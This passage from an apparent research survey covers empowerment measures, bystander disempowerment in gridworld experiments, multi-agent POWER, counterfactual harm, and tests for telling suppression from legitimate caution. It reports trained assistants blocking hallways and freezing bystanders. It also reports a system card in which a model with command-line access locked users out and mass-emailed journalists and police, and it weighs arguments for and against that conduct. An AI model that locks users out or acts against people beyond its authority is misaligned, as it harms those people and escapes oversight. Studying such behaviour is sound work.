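The result depends on how the person chooses actions. Maximum empowerment is the highest value any set of probabilities p(a) can give. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that this maximum measures an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses it. Effective empowerment is the value under one particular way of behaving. The table compares the two for a single move, assuming that a person who walks into a wall or a box stays put.

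| Surroundings | Maximum empowerment | Effective, moving at random | Effective, always moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Corridor running up and down | 1.58 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Same corridor, box blocking the way up | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0 |
| Boxed in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the corridor, the person can go up, go down or stay put, so their effective empowerment is at most the logarithm of three. Moving at random gives slightly less, because two of the four moves leave them in place. Someone who always moves up has no effective empowerment anywhere, because their action never varies.

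*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between maximum and effective empowerment. A hiker at the top of a mountain has high maximum empowerment, even while standing still, because there are many trails to choose from. Effective empowerment comes from actually taking different trails down.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made effective empowerment an objective for assistants. The assistant tries to increase the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow while the two interact. The objective covers only the person the assistant serves.

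### Defining disempowerment

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner added a bystander in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (November 2025), later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Their definition measures what the bystander can still influence, whereas relative reachability measured what the agent itself could still reach.

Let J_B(π) be the total empowerment the bystander can expect over time when the assistant follows policy π, with later steps discounted. The bystander's disempowerment is

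D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

where π_A is the trained assistant's policy and π_ref is that of a reference assistant. If D_B is positive, the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with the reference one.

Suppose a bystander spends three steps in the corridor and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. With the reference assistant, the corridor stays open and the bystander has 1.5 bits at every step, for a discounted total of 4.07. The trained assistant blocks one end after the first step, so the bystander has 1.5 bits at that step and 0.81 bits at each of the next two, for a discounted total of 2.89. The difference, D_B, is about 1.18 bits.

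### The theorem

The paper's theorem gives conditions under which D_B must be positive. It concerns local trade-off actions, which raise the user's expected future empowerment by at least δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B. Two more quantities matter:

- η is how much more the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time.
- ε_out is the most that all the other differences between the two assistants could give back to the bystander.

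The theorem states that

D_B ≥ η · δ_B − ε_out

so the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever η · δ_B is greater than ε_out.

The proof divides the difference between the two assistants into two parts. The first is the bystander's loss from the extra trade-off actions. There are at least η of these, and each reduces the bystander's influence by at least δ_B, so the loss is at least η · δ_B. The second part is everything else, such as the assistant opening a door elsewhere or the bystander ending up in a better place. By assumption, the net gain from this part is at most ε_out, so the bystander loses at least η · δ_B − ε_out overall. If η is 4, δ_B is 0.5 bits and ε_out is 1.2 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.8 bits. If ε_out is 3 bits instead, the bound is −1 bits, which doesn't show whether the bystander lost influence.

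The theorem's result follows largely from its assumptions. The user's gain, δ_U, does not appear in the bound. That gain suggests why an assistant trained to empower the user might choose trade-off actions, but the theorem assumes that the assistant chooses them. An assistant might not choose them if a harmless alternative helped the user just as much.

Yang and colleagues apply the theorem to bottlenecks, such as a hallway that the assistant can close with a box. Closing the hallway is an empowerment-reducing closure if the bystander can then reach only some of the states it could reach before and its expected future empowerment falls by at least δ_B. If doing so also helps the user by at least δ_U, it is a local trade-off action and the theorem applies.

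### Disempower-Grid

Disempower-Grid is a set of gridworlds built to test whether trained assistants choose such actions. Each gridworld contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and in some versions they have to touch a key first. They aren't competing, since one person's reward doesn't affect the other's and both can stand on the same goal square. But they can't walk through each other or move boxes, so they can get in each other's way.

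The researchers generated 400 layouts in four conditions and trained assistants on one of two objectives. The first was to increase the user's empowerment without seeing anyone's goal. The second was to make the user more likely to reach a goal that the assistant could see. Neither objective included the effect on the bystander. The trained assistants disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the condition and the objective.

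Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to help a user, not to reduce risk. Their study therefore shows that a person left out of an objective can lose influence, but it doesn't measure how often safety objectives cause this. A closer test would keep the same layouts and train the assistant to prevent collisions between the two people.

The percentages also depend on the layout generator, which starts the user in a spot with few ways out and puts boxes next to the user. It places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach the goal. The user therefore usually needs help, while the bystander starts with a clear route that could be blocked. This is a sensible way to look for a conflict, but the percentages are weak evidence of how common such conflicts are in homes or hospitals.

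#### How the assistants blocked people

The range from 27% to 96% shows that the assistant's objective and its powers over the boxes make a large difference. Four example grids in the November 2025 version show what different powers allowed assistants to do when they did not know anyone's goal.

| What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | It pushed a box into the hallway the bystander needed and never pulled it back |
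| Walk around and push boxes only | It helped the user less, but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without being on the grid | It still disempowered the bystander, although it had no body to block the way |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It used the freeze more and more as training went on |

In the push-and-pull example, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without moving the box. It could also have pulled the box back later. But the objective gave it no reason to do either, so the ability to pull didn't help the bystander. Removing that ability didn't help the bystander either, and it made the assistant less useful to the user.

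The freezing example comes closest to suppression, because the assistant acted directly on the bystander. Other people's movements can get in the user's way and make the user's actions matter less. Freezing the bystander removes that interference, which probably explains why the assistant learned to do it. The researchers did not tell the assistant to hinder anyone, and it used the freeze more as the user's empowerment rose.

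The bottleneck's location seems to matter more than whether the two people's goals conflict. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions of the push-and-pull grid, which had different key and goal positions but the same walls, boxes and starting positions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box into place.

The 2025 experiments also tested three simpler objectives in place of empowerment, rewarding the assistant for how many places the user could reach, how varied those places were, or how unpredictable the user's final position was. The assistant disempowered the bystander in all four example grids under each objective, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of the empowerment formula.

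### How good is the estimate?

Calculating empowerment exactly takes much more computation with each added step. With four possible moves, there are 64 sequences of three steps but more than a million of ten. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate it by simulating three steps ahead. In each simulation, the person makes a given first move, and then everyone, including that person, moves at random for two steps. The program repeats this many times for each possible first move and measures how much that move affects where the person ends up.

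This estimate gives much lower figures than maximum empowerment. On an open floor with nobody nearby, a person who can plan all three moves can finish in any of 16 cells, so their maximum empowerment is 4 bits. If the person chooses only the first move and the other two are random, the same formula gives 0.62 bits, because the random moves obscure most of the first move's effect. The estimate also records only the person's position, so it would miss lost influence over a key or a box. A blocked hallway more than three steps away does not lower the estimate until the person gets closer.

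Chance differences between simulations can also inflate the estimate of influence. Suppose a person has two moves, and each leads to either of two cells with equal probability, so the choice of move makes no difference and the true influence is zero. If the program tries each move only once, the two trials end in different cells half the time, giving an estimate of 1 bit. The average estimate is then half a bit. More trials shrink this error, and comparing two assistants with the same method should cancel some of it.

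The estimate assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it isn't always a lower bound on their true effective empowerment, although the 2025 version of the paper describes it as one. On the open floor, someone who moves at random has 2 bits of effective empowerment for a single move, while someone who always moves up has none. Random movement does give a lower bound on maximum empowerment, so the figures are best read as a cautious estimate of what the bystander could influence.

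#### People who follow fixed rules

The simulated people plan their routes with A*, a standard method for finding a shortest path to a goal, rather than moving at random. Their policies stay the same while the assistant learns. They can go around a box, but they can't learn to keep away from the assistant, ask it to move or complain to its owner.

Real bystanders could do all of these, which might reduce their losses. They might also give up on a route after being blocked a few times, and then they would lose more than the simulation shows.

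*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out a further difficulty in measuring the influence of people who pursue goals efficiently. Once the goal is known, such a person's actions follow from the situation, so they contain no free variation for mutual information to detect. If the estimate used the bystander's real route-planning policy with a fixed goal, it could show zero influence even as the bystander walked freely to the goal. Assuming that the bystander moves randomly avoids this problem, but D_B then measures the bystander's opportunities along the way, not what the bystander achieved.

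### Worse than a random assistant

The reference in the experiments was an assistant that acts at random. This choice can change the result, as the choice of reference action can in FeAR. A random assistant sometimes moves a box out of the bystander's way and, where freezing is possible, sometimes freezes the bystander.

Suppose a bystander has a discounted total of 10 bits with no assistant present, 12 with a random assistant and 11 with the trained one. The trained assistant has disempowered the bystander by 1 bit compared with the random assistant, but helped by 1 bit compared with no assistant. If the random assistant often got in the way and left the bystander with 8 bits, a trained assistant that left 9 would look helpful, even though the bystander would be better off with no assistant.

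Comparing the trained assistant with a random one shows what training adds, since both have the same powers, but not what the bystander was entitled to. If the hallway were the user's private property, or if the bystander had agreed to wait, a positive D_B might not mean the bystander was wronged.

### Influence is not welfare

A person can have a great deal of influence over things that don't matter to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven switches and three steps, and compare two robot policies. The first policy lets the person flip the switches but blocks every goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives them eight choices, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits of empowerment in total. The second policy freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the goals. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three times,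 or reach none, which makes 13 distinguishable histories and a maximum empowerment of 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, even though it blocks every goal.

The same problem affects a measure of loss. If a bystander lost the switches and gained access to all four goals, D_B could be positive even though the bystander was much better off. In the example grids, however, the assistants could lower both the bystander's influence and reward, because a hallway that leads to the goal matters to the bystander, unlike a board of useless switches.

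Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring a person's power by the goals that person could attain. For each possible goal g, C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, and the paper suggests 2. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, as on the open floor. If each attempt has only a 50% chance, the sum is 4 × 0.25, or 1, and the person has 0 bits. The exponent makes reliable choices count for more than unreliable ones. The calculation can also use a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. But someone has to decide which goals to include, and a person who cares about only one of them could still lose it without much change in the total.

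How closely the measures agree depends on the environment. In simple settings with a finite number of states, Ji and colleagues proved that high maximum empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new, unknown reward if the rewards are not biased towards particular outcomes. Without that condition, a highly empowered state may offer no such ability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared states in 1,000 random environments and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.58 between maximum empowerment and a score derived from goal attainment. They chose environments where every outcome was a possible goal, which favoured agreement between the two measures.

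### Multi-agent POWER

A second measure, called POWER, counts the reward an agent could expect to collect, averaged over many randomly chosen goals. It is therefore closer to goal attainment than to influence in bits. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used it to study a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze. For the human, H, in state s, it is

POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

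where V_H is the discounted reward the human can expect from that state onwards, R_H is the reward in the state itself, and γ is the discount factor. The average runs over the random reward functions of both agents. Subtracting R_H leaves only future rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the results on a comparable scale when γ changes.

The human first learns a policy for each of its reward functions without a trained AI present. The researchers then freeze those policies and train the AI against them. Training them in this order models an AI that learns much faster than people do, but it also means the human never adapts to the AI.

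The maze had 31 open cells, and the two agents' reward functions were unrelated. The researchers calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions, first when the agents could share a cell and then when they could not. A negative correlation means positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

| Planning | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
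|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Every correlation was negative, although the agents' goals were not opposed. When the agents could share cells, the human's POWER was lower when the AI stood where it had many routes open. In one pair of short-sighted examples, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. The AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

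Physical blocking had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Short-sighted agents each had less POWER when next to each other, so both had a reason to keep apart, and the conflict became milder. In the example above, the AI in the corridor now blocked the human's way, and the human's POWER there fell from 0.680 to 0.640.

For far-sighted agents, blocking made the conflict worse. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's was low, where the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this pattern appeared fairly suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. An AI that plans only a step or two ahead gains little from guarding a corridor, but one that plans further can benefit from controlling where the human goes.

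Part of that benefit comes from the reward setup. Each reward function gave a separate random value to every pair of human and AI positions, so the AI's reward depended on both. Trapping the human could therefore help the AI reach and keep a valuable combination. An AI rewarded only for its own position would have less reason to do this. But a collision penalty, like the one in the two-car merge, also depends on both agents' positions.

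The maze agents had random goals and no safety objective. High POWER in a blocking position means that blocking would be useful for many goals, but the AI might not block the human while pursuing any particular one. Disempower-Grid gives stronger evidence about behaviour, because its assistants learned to put boxes in the way and to freeze the bystander.

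## How to tell suppression from legitimate caution

An assistant that closes a hallway reduces a bystander's influence whether it does so to save its user a few steps or to keep people away from a chemical spill. To judge the case, an investigator has to find out where the safety gain came from and then whether the agent was entitled to get it that way.

A simple calculation helps with the source of the gain. It uses three estimates of the same risk:

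- The risk before the agent adopted its new policy.
- The risk under the new policy if everyone else went on acting as before.
- The risk under the new policy once everyone else has responded.

An agent's action can change the risk directly and through other people's responses. In the two-car merge, the crash risk was 10% if A did nothing and 2% if it either braked or forced B to brake. Suppose the risk would be 30% if A closed the gap and B held its speed. Then closing the gap raises the risk from 10% to 30%, and B's braking lowers it from 30% to 2%.

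| A's action | Before | Others act as before | Others respond | Points removed by A | Points removed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 10% | 2% | 2% | 8 | 0 |
| Forces B to brake | 10% | 30% | 2% | −20 | 28 |

Both manoeuvres cut the risk by 8 points, to 2%. If A brakes, it produces the whole reduction itself. If A forces its way in, it raises the risk by 20 points, and B's braking then lowers it by 28. An objective that measures only the final risk rewards A in the second case for safety that B provided.

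The middle figure also distinguishes a forced merge from an agreed one. If A edges over but backs off whenever B keeps its speed, the middle figure might be only 3%. A then needs B's help to get into the lane, but not to avoid a crash.

### Estimating the middle figure

The middle figure can come from a simulator but not from crash records, because real drivers respond to what A does. Researchers could record how the other simulated cars move while A follows its old policy, then run the new policy while those cars repeat the same movements whatever A does. The middle figure is the share of the new-policy runs that end in a collision.

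Some merging simulators already have most of what this requires. In the one Bouton and colleagues built, setting every driver's cooperation level to 0 makes drivers ignore a merging car until it has crossed the merge point. This is a slightly harsher test than having drivers act as before if some of them also yielded under the old policy.

Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, used unresponsive cars for a different purpose, to check whether a learned merging policy was fit to use. The policy collided in 48% of cases after training. Before letting it drive, their software simulated versions of the scene in which one nearby car slowed, held its speed or accelerated, regardless of what anyone else did. If the policy collided in too many of them, a rule-based driver took control instead. This greatly reduced collisions. Given that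 purpose, Hart and Knoll did not work out how much of the policy's safety came from other drivers.

A large share of a car's apparent safety can come from other drivers yielding to it. *Apollo World* (2026) reports tests of a simulated car in scenes chosen for their dense traffic. The car's collision rate was 2.1% among the most conservative simulated drivers, who yield more often, and 15.6% among the most aggressive. The aggressive drivers also put pressure on the car, so 15.6% is probably higher than the rate would be among drivers who merely failed to respond to it.

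Simulated cars that don't react to the tested car also cause crashes that wouldn't happen on a road. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving systems in 656 pairs of simulated episodes. In one episode of each pair, the other cars replayed recorded movements, and in the other they reacted to the tested car. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. The number of collisions that were its fault did not change significantly.

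A crude middle figure would penalise careful driving, because if A braked and the lorry behind it repeated its recorded movements, the lorry would hit A. A better simulator would let drivers keep a safe distance from the car in front without giving up their priority. Its designers would have to decide when A counts as in front. If A counts as in front as soon as its bumper crosses the line, B's forced braking would be treated as ordinary car-following and left out of the calculation.

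Evaluations should record events such as hard braking as well as collisions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022), a merging strategy that ignored other drivers' cooperativeness had to brake hard in every trial with an uncooperative driver behind. Such a policy could have a low crash rate among unresponsive drivers and still depend on their cooperation to merge safely and normally.

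### The closest existing method

No published study seems to have split a safety gain in this way for an agent trained on a safety objective. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) has the closest method, which divides the effect of changing one action between the later actions of all the agents and the change in their surroundings.

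In one example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overridden the AI at one step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The method attributes 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

The order of the steps matters, and this method reverses the order used in the three-figure calculation. For the merge, it would first estimate the risk if A did nothing but B braked as though A had cut in. If that risk were 4%, B's braking would get credit for 6 of the 8 points and A's manoeuvre for the other 2, so forcing would look like a small contribution to safety. The three-figure calculation gives the same total, but it also shows the danger that A created and left B to remove.

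Another difference is that the agents' share includes later actions by A, the agent under assessment, so it would count A's own corrections together with B's braking. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) avoids this by measuring only the effect that passes through a chosen set of agents, which could be B alone.

### Comparison with a norm-following driver

One objection is that all driving in traffic relies on other people yielding. Suppose a car with priority drives straight through a junction, with a crash risk of 1% if crossing traffic gives way and 40% if it doesn't. If relying on others to yield were enough to count as suppression, this driver would be suppressing the crossing traffic, and almost every other driver on the road would be doing the same.

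We can tell the difference by running the same test on a driver who follows the right-of-way rules. At the junction, that driver would also go straight on, with the same middle figure of 40%, so the car has done nothing unusual. In the merge, that driver would brake if put in A's place, with a middle figure of 2%. A's figure is 30%, and only the 28-point excess counts against it.

This driver plays the same part as the reference action in FeAR. George and colleagues suggest responsibility-sensitive safety as one source of reference actions. It is a set of driving rules that prescribes a "proper response" for each vehicle and should prevent collisions if everyone follows it. But they point out that human drivers may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out. A car that relied on B to respond properly could follow the rules and still be dangerous.

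A driver who always gives way would be a poor standard too. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, modelled people who learn from experience whether conservative or aggressive driving works better for them. If automated cars always yield, everyone in the model eventually drives aggressively. Drivers adapted in the same way when they went first at four-way stops because they knew a Waymo would wait.

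The effect of aggressive driving on crash risk depends on the encounter. Zhang and colleagues simulated two cars on a narrow road, with settings chosen to represent four types of encounter. In the type that includes stop-sign junctions, the crash risk was 0.078% when both cars drove conservatively and 0.109% when one was aggressive. In the type that includes high-speed lane changes, where slowing down can itself be dangerous, one aggressive car lowered the risk from 0.057% to 0.044%. Some assertiveness can therefore make everyone safer. However, the simulated drivers act only on their own short-term reward, so the model may overstate how readily real people take advantage of a conservative driver.

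Any comparison also depends on how researchers measure caution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades test runs from ultra-conservative to aggressive. Of 210 collision-free runs involving a right-turning vehicle, 78% were assertive or aggressive on one measure of distance, but 67% were ultra-conservative on sideways distance.

### The same outcome with different causes

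Research on harm deals with a similar problem, in which two actions have equally good results overall but one of them injures people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. The first kills nobody, but half of the people killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

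To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U is how well off the person is. The formula has the same form as the courtesy term for merging cars, so a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another. If the default is for A to brake, forcing B to brake harms B by 3 seconds, even though the crash rate is the same.

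One of the paper's examples shows a safety objective taking away an option that someone had chosen. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can leave the investment alone, scale it up or down, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Suppose the assistant maximises the expected return minus 0.004 times the variance:

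| Assistant's action | Expected return | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the investment alone | $100 | 10,000 | 60 |
| Scales it by the best amount (1.25) | $125 | 15,625 | 62.5 |
| Adds the clever trade | $110 | 10,000 | 70 |
| Cancels the investment | $80 | 0 | 80 |

The assistant cancels Alice's investment, although it could have earned her an extra $10 at no risk. The penalty covers all the variation in her return, including variation from market movements that the assistant did not cause, and only cancelling removes that variation. If the assistant is instead penalised for harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, it never lowers her expected return. The case is an invented mathematical example, but the variance penalty is a safety objective in the strict sense.

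Richens and colleagues also proved more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. So if a designer adjusts the weights on crashes and delay until forcing no longer improves the agent's score, those weights may favour forcing again when traffic changes. A harm penalty avoids this problem, but the agent needs a causal model of what would have happened under the default action.

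Accounts of harm can disagree when an outcome has several causes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes a counterfactual account from a causal one. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. On the causal account, it harms them if it causes something bad to happen to them. In the overdetermined case, two cars block the same speeds for B, and each has a FeAR of 0. Neither car harms B on the counterfactual account, but a causal account can treat the two together as the cause.

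*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm against a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In one of its examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin has missed a benefit, but nobody has harmed him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, it becomes plausible that he had a right to expect them and that Batman has harmed him. By the same reasoning, a market maker that quietly stops offering good prices more plausibly causes harm if it had promised to keep quoting them.

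### Five tests of a restriction

When a government restricts a right, courts in many countries test whether the restriction is proportionate. They ask whether the restriction has a legitimate aim and can achieve it, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. These questions, together with the work on harm, suggest five tests for an AI system that reduces other people's options.

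#### Could a less restrictive act have been as safe?

In the merge, braking would have been as safe as forcing and would have left B with all five speeds. Whether a restriction looks like suppression or legitimate caution depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the manufacturer can argue that the injury was justified. Bob agrees about what happened but replies that he could have avoided both the fence and the vehicle if the car had alerted him.

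Requiring alternatives to be equally safe can also make the test too lenient. If braking left a risk of 2.1% instead of 2%, forcing would pass, even though B would lose four speeds to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Courts therefore also weigh the benefit of a restriction against its burden.

#### Who bears the cost?

A restriction deserves more suspicion when the agent puts the whole burden on someone else to spare itself. But shifting a burden isn't always wrong. If driver A would lose 60 seconds by waiting and driver B would lose 1 second by slowing down, many drivers would expect B to make room.

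#### Who created the danger?

B was driving steadily in its lane, and the danger arose because A wanted to move into it. The problem is reciprocal, as Coase argued, but on the road, right-of-way rules settle who must yield. Other settings may have no such rule. For example, a market maker's risk comes from investors' orders, but the market maker invited those orders.

#### Did the agent have authority?

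*Digital Domination* (2025) applies the theory of republican liberty to AI. On this theory, people are unfree when they are dominated, meaning that someone else holds arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. They are free when they have what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "antipower", which gives them power in return over those who govern their lives. A police officer who stops traffic under a law that drivers can challenge may therefore threaten their freedom less than a company whose cars drive courteously today, if the company could change that overnight without anyone else having a say.

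Some philosophers define freedom as the absence of interference. Under this definition, B loses the same four speeds whether a police car or a commuter's car closes the gap, though police authority could justify the loss.

#### Can anyone appeal against the restriction or reverse it?

B can't appeal in the two seconds before it has to brake, and nobody can give back the three seconds it loses. But the same software may repeat the manoeuvre thousands of times, so being able to challenge the policy can matter more than being able to challenge one merge. Reversal also has to come in time. If a platform restores a deleted post after a month, the discussion may already be over.

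### When restricting people is justified

Some of the most successful safety measures work mainly by restricting people. Suppose a junction has a 10% chance of a crash each week. If the city installs traffic signals, the risk stays at 10% if drivers ignore them and falls to 1% if drivers obey. The entire 9-point reduction comes from the drivers' response, so judged by these three figures alone, traffic signals would look like pure suppression.

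Traffic signals generally pass these tests. A public authority installs them, they bind every driver alike, and each driver's wait at a red light lets someone else use a green light safely. A driver has fewer options at any one red light but can cross busy roads that would otherwise be nearly impassable. A red light at an empty junction at 3 a.m. still fails the first test because it protects nobody. People accept this because letting each driver decide when the rule applies would be less safe.

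Quarantine is harder to defend because it burdens a few people for the benefit of everyone else. If a health authority quarantines 100 people exposed to a disease and 5 are infected, it confines 95 who would not have infected anyone. The case for this is strong when the disease is serious, no test can yet identify the 5, the confinement is short and those confined can challenge it. Financial support also shifts some of the burden to the public. Most of this justification would not apply if a private company's software locked the same 100 people in their homes indefinitely, even though the medical benefit might be just as great.

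Someone who pins down a knife attacker takes away nearly all his options without a hearing. The attacker created the danger, and there may be no gentler way to stop him in time. Many legal systems allow anyone to use reasonable force in that situation, and a court can examine the decision afterwards.

A restriction therefore doesn't have to pass all five tests in full, because a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The driver at a red light, for example, has created no special danger, and the attacker gets no appeal beforehand. But all three measures would be much harder to defend if a far gentler alternative worked equally well.

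### A model that locks its users out

An AI model may encounter a case that resembles the attacker. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's behaviour in tests. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes its description of scenarios where users were committing serious wrongdoing. If the model had access to a command line and its instructions included something like "take initiative", it would frequently take "very bold action", including locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and law-enforcement officials. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions where the model might come across ethically questionable conduct.

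The account does not trace this behaviour to a safety objective. The behaviour is still a useful case for the tests, because locking someone out prevents harm only by removing that person's ability to act.

The one strong argument for the lock-out is that the user created the danger, provided the model has understood the situation correctly. The case is weakest on authority, because command-line access makes the model able to lock an account but doesn't entitle it to. An instruction to take initiative is too vague to establish that authority, especially if its author was thinking of ordinary coding work. A company could give clearer authority by stating which accounts the model may suspend, on what evidence, and who must confirm the decision.

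The model could also do something less restrictive, such as refusing to continue, which would be own-conduct safety, or alerting someone the company had chosen for that purpose. The best argument for a lock-out is that refusing may not be enough if the user can finish the job alone. A short suspension is easier to defend than an email to a journalist, because an administrator can restore a locked account but nobody can take back the email.

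Serious wrongdoing is rare and usually much harder to identify than a person attacking with a knife, so even a model that seldom makes mistakes can lock out mostly innocent users. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 sessions involve serious wrongdoing, and the model flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would lock out about 110 users, about 100 of them innocent.

### The tests applied to four cases

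The table applies the tests to one example from each area covered earlier. The trading and moderation figures come from the made-up examples of a market maker that moves its prices from one tick to two and a platform that lowers its blocking threshold.

| Test | Forced merge | Robotaxi stopped at a green light | Market maker widening its spread | Platform removing permitted posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
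| Three figures | Crash risk: 10%, 30%, 2% | Unknown | Expected squared inventory change: 24, 24, 10 | Harmful posts missed: 40, 40, 20 |
| Less restrictive act | Brake | Drive on or pull over, if it can | Hedge, or skew its prices | Better classifier or human review |
| Who bears the cost | B | Drivers behind | Mainly investors, in Han's simulation | Authors and readers |
| Who created the danger | A | Depends on why it stopped | Investors, at the maker's invitation | Authors of harmful posts |
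| Authority | None, as B has priority | Permission to drive, not to block a lane | Free to set its own prices, unless it has promised otherwise | Can enforce its rules, but these posts comply |
| Appeal or reversal | None at the time | Someone can move the car, but the delay remains | Investors can use a rival, if there is one | Complaints can restore posts |

The forced merge does badly on every test. The market maker does much better, though its three figures look worse than one might expect. If investors still sent 24 orders despite the wider spread, its inventory would be as risky as before. The whole reduction in risk therefore comes from investors who stop trading, but the maker has withdrawn only its own offer.

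The calculation has a different weakness when applied to moderation. If users post as before and the filter deletes more of their posts, applying the calculation literally gives 40, 20 and 20, attributing the whole gain to the platform. When an agent removes options directly, the middle figure should instead be the risk if the removal had no effect. This gives 40, 40 and 20, as in the table. These figures still omit the 300 extra permitted posts that the lower threshold blocked.

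For robotaxis, the missing figures matter more than any of the other answers. Waymo's published crash rate corresponds to the third figure, because it measures what happened after other people had responded. The company could estimate the middle figure by simulating encounters from its driving logs with the other road users holding their course for a second or two. Putting a human driver who follows the right-of-way rules through the same encounters would show how much reliance on others is normal.

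## Training agents to count what others lose

Investigators can apply these tests only after an agent has acted, but designers can change its reward beforehand so that it scores less when others lose. The courtesy term did this for one human driver. Other methods do it for teams of learning agents, for whoever uses a place next, and for people whose goals the agent doesn't know.

### Dividing the penalty for a shared limit

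In the corridor example from Cao and colleagues, one delivery robot carries an urgent package and the other is on its way to collect one. Waiting is therefore worse for the loaded robot, but the shared constraint does not favor having the other robot wait instead.

The usual training method adds the same penalty to both robots' rewards, and in the paper's illustration both robots then wait. Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), the method that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, instead gives each agent a responsibility share, which is the fraction of the penalty charged to it. Agent i trains on

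r_eff,i = rᵢ − Σₖ N · λₖ · ρᵢₖ · cₖ

where rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, cₖ is the shared cost for constraint k, λₖ is the weight on that cost, N is the number of agents and ρᵢₖ is agent i's share. The shares for each constraint add up to 1. If they are equal, the formula reduces to the usual r − λc.

Suppose λ is 10 and the loaded robot's share is 0.2. Each unit of collision cost then takes 2 × 10 × 0.2 = 4 points from the loaded robot and 16 from the empty one, so the empty robot now has a much stronger reason to wait.

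During training, the weight changes according to

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + β(Ĉₖ − dₖ))

where Ĉₖ is the total cost measured so far, dₖ is the limit and β is the step size. This is the usual update for a constraint, and it depends only on the team's total cost, not on which agent pays. Changing the shares therefore moves the pressure from one agent to another without relaxing the limit.

To learn the shares, LiRA copies the agents partway through training, trains the copies for a few more updates, and estimates which change in the shares would raise welfare, the sum of the agents' ordinary rewards. It then discards the copies and continues training the original agents with the new shares.

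### The same total with different losses

Cao and colleagues proved that changing the shares can change welfare while every active constraint stays at its limit. The theorem applies when the agents are at an equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing only its own behaviour. It also requires smooth rewards and costs with a convex shape, which ensures that each set of shares leads to only one equilibrium.

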